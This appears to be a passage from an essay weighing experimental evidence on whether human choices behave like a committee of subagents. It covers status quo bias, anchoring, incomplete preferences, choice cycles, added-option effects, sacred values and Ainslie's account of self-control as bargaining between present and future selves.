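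The equations would hold exactly if 17% of the students always kept the existing option and the rest chose as they would have without one. They would hold equally well if every student felt a slight pull towards the existing option. Only the first resembles a veto. The two cannot be distinguished from this experiment, because no student answered the same question twice.

Another question shows more clearly how people's choices shifted. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, and they learned how much the previous commissioner had given the town.

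| Previous amount for the town (acre-feet) | Kept it | Most common answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21% | 150,000 (52%) | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 48% | 200,000 (48%) | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 6% | 200,000 (46%) | 200,000 |

A veto committee could give the most common answer in all three cases. Suppose one member wants the town to have 150,000 acre-feet, another wants 200,000, and the committee considers changes of 50,000 at a time. Starting from 100,000, it moves up to 150,000 and stops, because the next step would hurt the first member. From 300,000, it moves down to 200,000 and stops. If it starts at 200,000, it stays there.

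Samuelson and Zeckhauser's own explanation is anchoring, in which a person starts from a number she has seen and adjusts it too little. A single agent who does this would also give a higher answer after a higher starting point. One could test which account is right by asking her again, with her last answer as the new starting point. If she had adjusted too little, she should move closer to her best estimate, whereas a committee of subagents would give the same answer again.

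A question about office rents shows how a bonus can overcome people's refusal to switch. Students imagined running a consulting firm in either an old building or a newer, better located one, with the landlord paying all moving costs. On average, those in the old building would move if its rent was up to about 10% below the newer building's, while those in the newer building would move only if the old one was at least about 22% cheaper. If the difference was between those figures, such as 15%, the average student would stay in whichever building the firm occupied. Outside that range, the difference in rent was enough to make one group move.

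In a further experiment, the existing arrangement was the student's own earlier choice. Students leased aircraft for an airline for two years in a row and could change the lease for free. In the cleanest version, 62% leased a large fleet when the first year's forecast was bad, compared with 79% of those who faced the same bad forecast in the second year, after a good first year. Many of the second group gave up one aircraft and kept the rest, which suggests partial adjustment. Results from the other versions were mixed, and in one the differences were opposite to those expected, though not significant.

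Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that loss aversion cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias also appeared in questions that didn't describe the options as gains or losses, such as choosing a car's colour or dividing a safety budget. Both examples are weak evidence for this. When other researchers repeated four of the original questions, they found the bias in three, including the one about the budget, but not in the one about colour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also concede that a student might sensibly assume somebody had a good reason for the existing budget division, and a person with one utility function can learn from the status quo in this way.

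### Health plans, pensions and defaults

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked for status quo bias in real decisions. In 1986, about 9,200 Harvard employees were spread across eight health plans, and fewer than 4% changed plan that year. Employees may have stayed because they liked their plans, so the two economists compared long-standing members with new employees of the same age, who were choosing for the first time. Among those aged 42 to 51, 23% of new employees chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The gap was similar or proportionally larger in the other age groups.

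Changing plans can mean changing doctors, though, and someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has more to lose than a newcomer. Comparing several unfamiliar plans also takes time. Either reason could lead a person with a single utility function to keep her current plan.

The bias barely appeared with one new plan. In 1985, Blue Cross introduced a version with lower premiums and higher deductibles that still let members choose their own doctors, and 466 people moved to it from the standard plan within a year. A subagent that cares about keeping the same doctor has no reason to veto such a move. But being able to keep the same doctor also removes the main drawback of switching, and a familiar name makes the plan easier to understand. The committee model and its rivals all predict that people move more readily to an option that resembles what they have.

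University staff were just as slow to change their pension allocations. Each year they could change, free of charge, how they divided future contributions between a stock fund and a fund of bonds and other loans. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, although the average member had belonged for 12 years. Yet new and long-standing members of the same age mostly divided their money in similar ways, so there is little sign that the past affected their choices. Someone who never changes her allocation is not path-dependent if she would have chosen the same one from any starting point. One in four members described their original division as a guess, which makes a settled preference less likely but is not evidence of a dispute between subagents.

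Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that, in everyday life, people may not notice that there is a decision to make. This matters for defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. When an employee never opens the letter about her pension, no subagent has vetoed a change, because she has not considered one. An employer could separate inattention from refusal by requiring everyone to tick a box for one of the options. If most people then switch from the default, they had probably overlooked the alternatives. If people with different defaults examine the alternatives and still keep the one they were given, a veto becomes a possible explanation, along with loss aversion and the suspicion that the default is a recommendation.

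### Brands and habits

A stable brand choice can begin almost by accident. In 1980, the brewer Schlitz held live television tests in which 100 confirmed Budweiser drinkers tasted both beers from unmarked containers. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. Guessing would also produce an even split, so taste alone probably did not keep these drinkers loyal.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a model by Richard Schmalensee in which learning is enough to create such loyalty. A buyer picks one of two brands that look equally promising, finds that it works, and so has no reason to risk the other. Had she started with the other brand and found it reliable, she would have stayed with that one. Which switch she refuses therefore depends on her history, even though she has a single utility function throughout. Reliable information that the other brand works just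 as well would remove her reason to refuse, but it would not break a habit.

Habits can last a long time and end abruptly. One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's colleagues ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years. Then he ordered chicken salad one day and has eaten it ever since. Anyone who models him as a committee of subagents with fixed membership would have to explain why all the members approved that change but no other.

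In 2012, the economists Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow reported that when people move to another part of the United States, the region they left still influences which brands they buy. Shoppers choose afresh on each trip and give up nothing they own when they switch brands. A subagent's veto can therefore explain their loyalty only if the subagent counts "the brand I usually buy" as a possession. Habit and acquired taste can explain the loyalty without that assumption.

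### Prices that depend on the first question

A different kind of path dependence appears when people price products. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. For each product, they asked the students whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball, so the number affected the prices much more than the ranking.

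A fixed veto committee does not predict this, because it would pay up to its lowest member's valuation, and a question about an irrelevant number changes neither what she owns nor what any member wants. A theorist could add a hidden state that records the first number, but then the hidden state would explain the result.

In later experiments, Ariely and his co-authors paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise, so the listeners could sample exactly what they were pricing. In one, 90 students stated the lowest payment they would accept for noises of three lengths. For the ten-minute noise, those who priced it first asked for $5.16 on average, while those who had already priced two shorter noises asked for $7.15. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but they adjusted up or down from their own first answers.

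In another experiment, 44 students heard three noises, each after a question that mentioned a possible payment. For half the students, the payments rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the other half the order was reversed. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three amounts, but those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 asked for 45. The first amount therefore influenced them more than the latest, though someone who treated the amounts as information would have had no reason to give the first one more weight.

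Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone asks her about a price within that range, she answers for whatever reason is at hand, then treats her answer as a precedent. The range resembles the disagreement between committee members, but the precedent doesn't involve a veto. It also makes it harder to infer utilities from behaviour, because a person who remembers her past choices and tries to be consistent with them will seem to have stable preferences even if the first choice was arbitrary. This problem applies equally to the utilities of supposed subagents and those of a single agent.

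The effect of arbitrary numbers on prices may be smaller than these results suggest. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the earlier studies of anchored preferences as inconsistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of numerical judgement, reports a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. But it found evidence of smaller or absent effects when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate, and both conditions held in the keyboard experiment. The effect of the order of the noises is separate evidence, because the earlier number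 was the listener's own, but it comes from one experiment with 90 people.

### Does choosing change what people want?

If an earlier choice can shape a later price, it may also change what a person likes. In the usual test, someone rates several items, chooses between two that she rated equally, and rates everything again. She tends to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists have often explained this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, which she reduces by deciding that she chose well. In terms of subagents, the one that favoured the chosen item might have gained strength from winning.

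Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the same pattern can appear even when preferences don't change. Suppose a woman's true liking for two posters is 6 and 4, but her ratings contain some error and she gives both a 5. When she chooses, she is more likely to take the one she really likes better. If she does, and her second ratings are accurate, they are 6 and 4. The gap between her ratings has grown by 2 points although her preferences stayed the same, because her choice gave the experimenter information about them that wasn't in the first ratings.

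A fairer comparison would include people who rate the posters twice and choose only afterwards. If the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected posters grows as much as it does for people who choose before the second rating, choosing did not cause it. If it grows less, that would suggest that choosing had an effect, but the experimenter would still have to find out whether a subagent had gained strength or a single agent had talked herself into preferring the poster she chose.

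### How large a bonus ends the refusal

Exchange experiments can reveal more when the experimenter adds money to one of the two items instead of offering a plain swap. The experimenter can then find the range of bonuses over which a person refuses to swap in either direction. The rival explanations make different predictions about what widens or narrows that range.

| Explanation | What the range depends on |
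|---|---|
| Veto committee | How much the members disagree about the two items |
| Fixed switching cost | Nothing about the items, so it is the same for every pair |
| Loss aversion | How much the person values what she would give up |
| Habit | How long she has used the item she has |
| Learning | How little she knows about the other item |

If two mugs differ only in colour and no subagent cares much about colour, a committee should swap one for the other for a few cents. A person with a switching cost of $1 should want more than $1, just as she would when exchanging a mug for equally valuable chocolate. If she values each mug at $5 and losses count double, simple loss aversion predicts that she will want at least another $5 to swap. This prediction doesn't follow if she counts losses separately for qualities such as warmth, beauty and taste, since the second mug is just as good as the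 first on almost all of them. But then each quality acts much like a member of the committee, and the two accounts are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

This comparison requires testing the same person in both directions and on several pairs of items. Knetsch tested different students in each direction, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser did the same with office rents, so their results give averages but not each person's range. The theorist would also have to predict from other evidence which pairs the subagents disagree about. Otherwise, the only evidence that they disagree about mugs and chocolate would be the wide range that their disagreement is supposed to explain.

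People's choices are path-dependent in several ways, but in the cases here, most people showed the pattern that vetoes predict only when exchanging mugs and chocolate. Loss aversion predicts the same refusals, so even that result gives little reason to prefer the committee model. The evidence for a committee is weaker still for brands, pensions and anchored prices, where habit, inattention or memory of an earlier answer would explain the behaviour without any conflict between subagents. The data make it reasonable to describe some refusals to swap as if subagents had vetoed them, but they don't justify Wentworth's generalisation to most human behaviour, and they give almost no support to the claim that separate parts of the brain are responsible.

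## Experiments on indecision, cycles and added options

Either vetoes or loss aversion could explain why people refuse to swap, so evidence for subagents has to come from other patterns of choice. Vetoes should produce indecision, majority voting should produce cyclic preferences, and compromise between two subagents should produce choices that change when a third option is added. A single agent who makes mistakes will occasionally seem to show any of these patterns, so each result should be compared with what mistakes alone would produce.

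### Paying to postpone and leaving it to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling once found two attractive encyclopaedias in a bookshop and bought neither, though he would have bought one if the other had not been there. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat the story to show what people may do when they are not forced to choose. A small discount on either encyclopaedia would have led him to buy it if he had been indifferent between the two, but might not have if he could not rank them.

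Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this difference to measure indecision. Participants could commit to a gamble or a sum of cash, each with a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose a week later. An indifferent person should commit, because the gamble with a bonus is better than either the gamble or the cash without one. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted as undecided anyone who gave up both bonuses to keep the choice open, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

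In this design, someone who clearly prefers the cash can look undecided through a single mistake, overlooking the small bonus on the cash. When the alternative is committing to the gamble, she is right to keep the choice open, since she can still take the cash next week. Postponing can also be sensible for a person with a complete ranking, if she expects to learn something or to feel differently in a week.

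In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked participants to choose between two urns 21 times. Each urn held 100 balls, all red or black in some mix, and participants won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out of the selected urn. Nobody in the room knew the mix in one urn. The mix in the other was known and changed by five balls at a time, from all red to all black. Participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a random device picked the urn for them.

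Someone with a definite estimate of how many winning balls the unknown urn holds should be indifferent at most once. If she thinks it holds 40, she should prefer the known urn when it holds 45 and the unknown urn when the known one holds 35. About half the participants chose the indifferent option more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment, hardly anyone did. Carelessness or a failure to notice small differences should have affected both versions, so this is good evidence that the indecision was more than noise.

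Indecision about the unknown urn is much weaker evidence of competing subagents, because the subagents would all want the same €15 and would differ only about how likely the urn was to pay. In the other version, subagents with different attitudes to risk should have disagreed about whether to gamble or take the safe payment, but the indecision nearly disappeared.

Some people may like leaving things to chance. The version of Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* published in 2019 added an experiment to separate this preference from indecision. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the people who repeatedly left the decision to chance were never willing to pay a small amount to do so, and about a third always were. Those who always paid seem to have wanted the randomness itself, which a complete ranking can include. If as many people left the decision to chance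 as before, only about a quarter of all participants fit the indecision account well.

### Choosing headsets

Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed participants all 26 menus that contain two or more of five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu. The other could postpone by answering "I'm not choosing now", at a cost of 50p or £1 if the researchers later drew that person and that menu for a real prize. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. The analysis covered 282 people across two experiments.

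Of the 154 people who could postpone, 35% did so at least once, on about 12 menus on average. For 71% of the 154, a single ranking could explain all the choices the person made, leaving out postponed menus, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. This fits the idea that people contradict themselves when forced to choose between options they cannot rank.

But people who skip menus also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who picked headsets at random. Almost none were consistent across all 26 menus, but about 10% were consistent on just the menus where the second group made choices. Subtracting these rates from the groups' actual rates reduces the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to 4.

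The rule that best described most of those who postponed was to choose only when one option was at least as good as all the others. A committee would follow this rule if it acted only when every member ranked the same option first or joint first. The rule fitted 81% of these people better than a complete ranking did, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly. The comparison with a complete ranking favours the rule, though, because every postponement counts as an error under a complete ranking.

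Many people evidently postponed for some reason other than being torn between headsets. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed even when the menu contained only one headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, leaving 86 in that group, and found that including them would have made the main results stronger. Participants in this experiment could try the headsets before making a final decision, so some may have postponed to get more information. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people postponed about as often in the second experiment, where they could not try the headsets.

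A questionnaire gives better support for indecision. When people had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third and 70% of the most decisive third each made choices that all fit a single ranking. When they could postpone choosing, the figures were 78% and 72%. A deadlocked committee would behave like the indecisive people, but so would a single agent who is unsure what she likes. People who had to choose also became more consistent over time without any new information, as would someone working out her own tastes.

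### People who say they don't know

The most direct way to study indecision is to ask people about it. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could prefer either gamble, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's tastes, then chose a gamble for her based on that estimate. They left out answers of "I don't know", so participants had no reason to guess.

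Participants mostly distinguished between ranking two gambles the same and saying they didn't know. When the researchers asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In other comparisons, they tended to rank gambles the same if the payments were similar and to say they didn't know if the payments were far apart. Overall, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons.

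In a committee, a cautious subagent might prefer a gamble that pays $9 or $11, while a bold one might prefer a gamble that pays $2 or $14. Nielsen and Rigotti find that indecision came more from tastes than from beliefs about the world. The share of people who ever said they didn't know was 37%, and telling people the exact chances hardly changed it. But one person who is unsure how much risk she likes would give the same answers as the two subagents.

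Other methods give very different shares of undecided people. Nielsen and Rigotti mention early experiments in which the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know", and about 10% of people showed indecision. In a later experiment, 87% reported being unsure at least once, but they also had to state the point where they would switch from one option to the other, so they lost nothing by being unsure. The share therefore depends heavily on what an experiment counts as indecision and what people lose by admitting it.

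Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people choose without the option of saying they didn't know. When people had stated a firm preference, they now chose the other gamble 14% of the time. Counting these reversals as hidden indecision raises the share of people with incomplete preferences to 98%. Noise alone could produce a figure that high. If each person stated about 45 firm preferences, and each preference had an independent 14% chance of reversal, 99.9% of people would reverse at least one.

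When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, participants failed to say they preferred it 11% of the time. These failures were noise, since no subagent that wants money could have objected to the better gamble. However, reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80. That fits hidden indecision, but a person with one utility function would also make more mistakes in comparisons that most people find hard.

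Indecision may be more common in moral choices. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forcing an answer hides whether the person was decided, indifferent or in conflict. In its example, a participant is asked to choose between two kidney patients, one who would live ten more years and has a dependant, and one who would live twenty more years and has none. Letting people report conflict and indifference separately would show which questions leave them in conflict, but not whether the conflict is between subagents.

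### Cycles

Someone whose preferences are transitive but incomplete, because she is undecided between some options, may choose in a cycle when forced to choose (*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, 2019). Nielsen and Rigotti found violations of transitivity in 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of firm preferences when people could say they didn't know.

A simple model of noise predicts even more cycles than this. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, but makes an error in each comparison with probability e. She chooses in a cycle if she gets only A against C wrong, or gets only A against C right. The chance of this is

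(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

Suppose a person ranks three options consistently but errs in each comparison with independent probability e. Her choices form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), and her answers to a repeated comparison differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Cycles should therefore be half as common as reversals, so a reversal rate of 14% implies cycles in about 7% of triples. This is only a rough estimate, because errors are probably rarer in easy comparisons, but it leaves few cycles to be explained by a majority vote among subagents.

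The best-known evidence for systematic cycles comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4, with the chance of winning rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. He expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize, but to pick the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most likely to show this pattern, and asked each about every pair 20 times. Most of the eight chose in the cyclic direction more often than not. Because of the screening, the result shows that cycles can occur but not how common they are.

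In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that Tversky had used the wrong test. He looked for people who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on more than half of the occasions. But a person could do that while having a transitive ranking on every occasion, if her ranking varied. A better test adds up how often she makes each of the three choices:

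P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A ranking without ties cannot put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so it agrees with at most two of the three choices. The total therefore cannot exceed 2 on average, however often her ranking changes. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found that many of them were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

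This test can distinguish between some kinds of committee. In the earlier example, three subagents choosing a flat by majority vote would follow the cycle every time, giving a total of 3. If they took turns instead, each of the three choices would occur two times in three, giving a total of exactly 2. The reanalysis therefore counts against fixed majority voting, but it cannot distinguish subagents that take turns from a single agent whose tastes fluctuate.

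A single agent can even produce a majority cycle without any change in her utility function. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model a person who deliberately takes the best option with probability α and otherwise picks on impulse, more often taking options that stand out. The chance that she chooses x from a menu S is

(1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of w over S) + α if x is the best option in S,

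and just the first term if it isn't. Suppose she ranks A above B and B above C, α is 0.3, and the weights for how much A, B and C stand out are 1, 2 and 4. She then takes A over B and B over C 53% of the time, but C over A 56% of the time. Her total is only about 1.6, so she passes Regenwetter's test. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that one can also read the formula as describing two selves, one that maximises and one that randomises, and choices alone cannot decide between the two readings.

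### How well one utility function fits

A test for cycles gives a yes-or-no result, but economists can also measure how far someone's choices are from fitting a single utility function. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 decisions each. Each time, participants divided a budget between two accounts, and a random draw with equal chances determined which account paid out. The price of a point in each account changed between decisions.

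Suppose a woman chooses bundle X when Y would have cost 95% of her budget, then chooses Y when X would have cost 90%. The choices contradict each other, because each suggests that she prefers the bundle she took. If her budgets had been just under 95% as large, she could not have afforded Y in the first decision, and the contradiction would disappear. Her score is therefore 0.95, and someone without contradictions scores 1. The average score in the Dutch sample was 0.88, so budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions.

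One utility function thus describes these choices fairly well, but not perfectly. People with higher scores also tended to have more household wealth, as one would expect if low scores reflected poor decision-making, but a low score could result from error, inattention or internal conflict. A high score is also consistent with a committee of subagents, since a committee that always maximised a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities would score 1.

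People also become easier to describe with one utility function when they face the same decisions again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people 15 menus of gambles five times each, without feedback, and let them avoid a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that all fitted one strict ranking, nearly twice the share in the first round. About a quarter fitted one ranking across all five rounds, if ties were allowed. They seldom avoided a choice, and did so mostly on the harder menus.

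Practice should remove mistakes but not end a conflict between subagents with stable utilities, unless the subagents reach the kind of agreement that Wentworth and Lorell describe. Dohmen and Gerasimou also found that people with higher scores on cognitive ability tests were more consistent and more likely to improve. The error account explains this easily, whereas a subagent theory would need an additional explanation for why subagents agree more in people with higher scores.

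Not all recent evidence favours one utility function. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that failures of completeness and transitivity appear together in its data on choices under uncertainty. It also notes that nobody has yet tested a model that allows both. If the pattern holds, it will also count against Wentworth's theory, which rules out cycles.

### Adding an option

Noise cannot explain every effect of adding an option. In the model with impulses, a new option takes some of the impulsive choices away from the others, so no existing option can be chosen more often than before. This also holds if a person draws a complete ranking at random and chooses its top option, or if subagents take turns in a way that does not depend on the menu. If an option is chosen more often when the menu grows, that is therefore evidence against all three accounts.

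Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported such cases in 1992. When they offered people $6 or an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When they offered another group a less attractive pen as well, 46% took the elegant pen and 2% took the less attractive one. This increase is called the attraction effect, but each group had only about a hundred people, so chance could produce a gap nearly as large as these ten points. In another test, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When an expensive camera was also available, 57% chose the mid-priced camera and only 22% chose the cheap one. This shift is called the compromise effect.

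De Clippel and Eliaz's model of two bargaining subagents predicts both the attraction effect and the compromise effect. They noted that in Simonson's original 1989 study, the same people showed both effects to roughly the same degree, which suggests a common cause. But the attraction effect has since proved fragile.

In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the attraction effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a numerical quality rating. In a similar paper that year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. The effect's discoverers, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, replied that it should not appear when people already have strong preferences or fail to notice that the added option is worse.

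This reply also partly protects the bargaining model, since a subagent cannot rank one hotel room below another if the person hasn't noticed the difference. But if the effect depends on numbers laid out in a table, a simpler explanation is that the table makes one comparison easy, and a single agent can use that comparison as a reason to choose the option that wins it.

Later experiments used tasks with no competing goals. In 2013, Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues asked people which of several rectangles had the largest area, and found both the attraction effect and the compromise effect. This judgement doesn't require one subagent that wants tall rectangles and another that wants wide ones. In 2018, Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling used similar shapes and found a reversal, in which adding a smaller rectangle made people less likely to choose the one it resembled. Fallback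 bargaining between a height subagent and a width subagent would predict the attraction effect but not the reversal.

### Refusing to put a price on something

Some people will not trade a human life, a holy place or a forest for any amount of money. Psychologists say such people hold sacred values. Their refusals look like vetoes, because a subagent that cares only about the forest would lose from its sale at any price. Random mistakes cannot explain a refusal at every price, because they would lead people to accept some offers.

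But people also have social reasons to refuse. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a million dollars on saving a boy's life and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy, but they thought more of him for taking his time when he had to choose between two boys. Anyone who expects such judgements has a reason to dismiss the question at once, whether or not there is a sum she would accept.

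*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) also cites a 1988 study by Tversky and others as evidence that people's preferences differ systematically depending on whether they choose between options or adjust one to match another. In one problem from the study, a road-safety programme that cost $55 million would leave 500 casualties a year, and one that cost $12 million would leave 570. About two-thirds of people who chose between the two preferred the expensive programme. Others had to fill in a missing cost that would make the programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 4% would prefer the expensive one. Random error would not shift the answers so far in one direction. If a subagent had a firm veto on trading lives for money, most people would not have named a figure.

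In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace agreements. Those who treated the issues as sacred opposed an agreement more strongly when it included money, but less strongly when the other side made a symbolic concession. Extra money should not make any subagent worse off unless one of them regards the payment as an insult, and a single agent who minds being bribed would react in the same way.

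A small risk of harm is a better test of a true veto. If a subagent cares only about the forest, and the committee satisfies the independence axiom, the committee should reject a one in a million chance of losing the forest as firmly as a certain loss, however much money comes with it. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people who called a value absolute would compromise it when the harm was small or unlikely enough, or after they had thought of exceptions. Such people give the value great weight but have no subagent that vetoes every loss of it.

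## Self-control as bargaining between present and future

In the conflicts discussed so far, subagents want different things, such as a mug and a bar of chocolate. George Ainslie's theory of self-control starts from a conflict that can arise even in a person who wants only reward, because she values a reward much more when it is about to arrive. On Monday a consultant plans to work on Thursday evening, but on Thursday she watches films. Ainslie treats her Monday and Thursday selves as having different interests and explains self-control as a bargain between them.

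### How a preference can reverse

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which the value falls by the same proportion for each day of delay. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, argue that the natural curve in people and animals is hyperbolic instead. A reward that would be worth A immediately is worth

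A / (1 + kD)

after a delay of D, where k measures how impatient the person is.

Suppose relaxing is worth 6 to the consultant on the evening she does it, an hour of work is worth 10 the following day, and k is 1 per day. The table shows how she values each option at the start of the first evening.

| Evening | Relaxing | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Tomorrow | 3.00 | 3.33 |
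| In two days | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| In three days | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Total | 12.50 | 12.83 |

She would rather relax tonight and work on every later evening. But when tomorrow evening comes, relaxing will be the immediate option, and she will again prefer it. This could not happen with exponential discounting. If each day of delay reduced a reward to 80% of its value, she would value working tonight at 8 and relaxing at 6, and the ratio would be the same for every later evening.

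Experiments have found such reversals with real rewards. Ainslie and Monterosso cite a 1995 study by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein in which more than 90% of participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum of money to a larger, later one as the delay to both increased. Random mistakes cannot explain this result because they would produce switches in both directions.

### Each choice as a precedent

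Ainslie uses the term "interest" for the habits and tactics a person learns in pursuit of a particular reward. A person's interest in relaxing and her interest in finishing a report are incompatible, and each sometimes prevails. An interest that prevails now must take into account the others that will prevail later, or they will undo its work.

The totals in the table suggest how an interest in later rewards could win. If the consultant had to make the same choice on all four evenings, she would choose to work, by 12.83 to 12.50. Hyperbolic curves are steep at short delays and flat at long ones, so bundling tonight's choice with later ones favours the larger, later reward. Under exponential discounting, bundling would not change the ranking, because working would be ahead or behind by the same proportion every evening.

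Nothing forces her to treat all four evenings alike, however. As she sees it tonight, the possible plans have these values:

| | Works on the other three evenings | Relaxes on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Works tonight | 12.83 | 11.50 |
| Relaxes tonight | 13.83 | 12.50 |

Relaxing tonight is worth 1 more, whatever she does later. She will reason the same way tomorrow, and if she always gives in, she ends up with 12.50 instead of 12.83. Ainslie compares the woman on successive evenings to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

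She can escape if she treats tonight's choice as a precedent. Working on the other three evenings adds 1.33, so giving up 1 tonight is worthwhile if it raises the chance that she works on those evenings by more than 75 percentage points. If she looks ahead over ten evenings, an increase of about 28 points is enough. A personal rule, such as always working for an hour after dinner, makes each choice matter more because she will see any lapse as a sign that the rule has failed.

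Ainslie and Monterosso support this with a thought experiment. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, and an angel tells her that from tomorrow she is destined to smoke a pack a day. Refusing today's cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse only while her future smoking is uncertain, which suggests that the refusal matters to her as a precedent.

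The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that this confuses evidence with causes. If tonight's choice only shows what sort of person the consultant is, working tonight won't make her any more likely to work tomorrow. Ainslie can reply that her confidence affects what she does. If she expects to break the rule tomorrow, she has less reason to keep it tonight, so a lapse that lowers her confidence can lead to further lapses.

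Successive selves cannot bargain quite as two people can, because tomorrow's self can't punish tonight's, who will no longer be there. Ainslie and Monterosso acknowledge this but argue that the prospect of later lapses still works as a threat, even though each later self would lapse for her own reasons.

A person who wants to give in without losing faith in her rule needs an excuse. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, give examples such as claiming that New Year's Eve doesn't count or that one is on holiday. They also describe a smoker who promises to pay her family a fine whenever they catch her smoking, then arranges pointless trips out of town to smoke undetected. Such excuses and loopholes would serve no purpose if each cigarette were an isolated choice.

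The interests Ainslie describes are not subagents in the full sense, because their rewards are all compared on a single scale. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that a person must be able to compare all rewards this way, or there would be choices she could not make. They also cite brain imaging in which money, juice and attractive faces activate the same reward circuitry. On this view, an interest in relaxing prevails when its discounted reward is the largest available, and it has no ranking of its own over all possible outcomes. A member of a veto committee who cares only about pepperoni would not give it up for any sum of money, but in Ainslie's internal market a large enough competing reward always prevails.

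### Planners, doers and temptation

Other economists treated the long-term view as a separate self. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending, or take options away by joining a pension scheme. Thaler and Shefrin compared this to a firm's owner controlling employees. Unlike an employee, however, a doer cannot hold out for better terms, because it exists for only a moment and cannot offer a concession now in return for one later.

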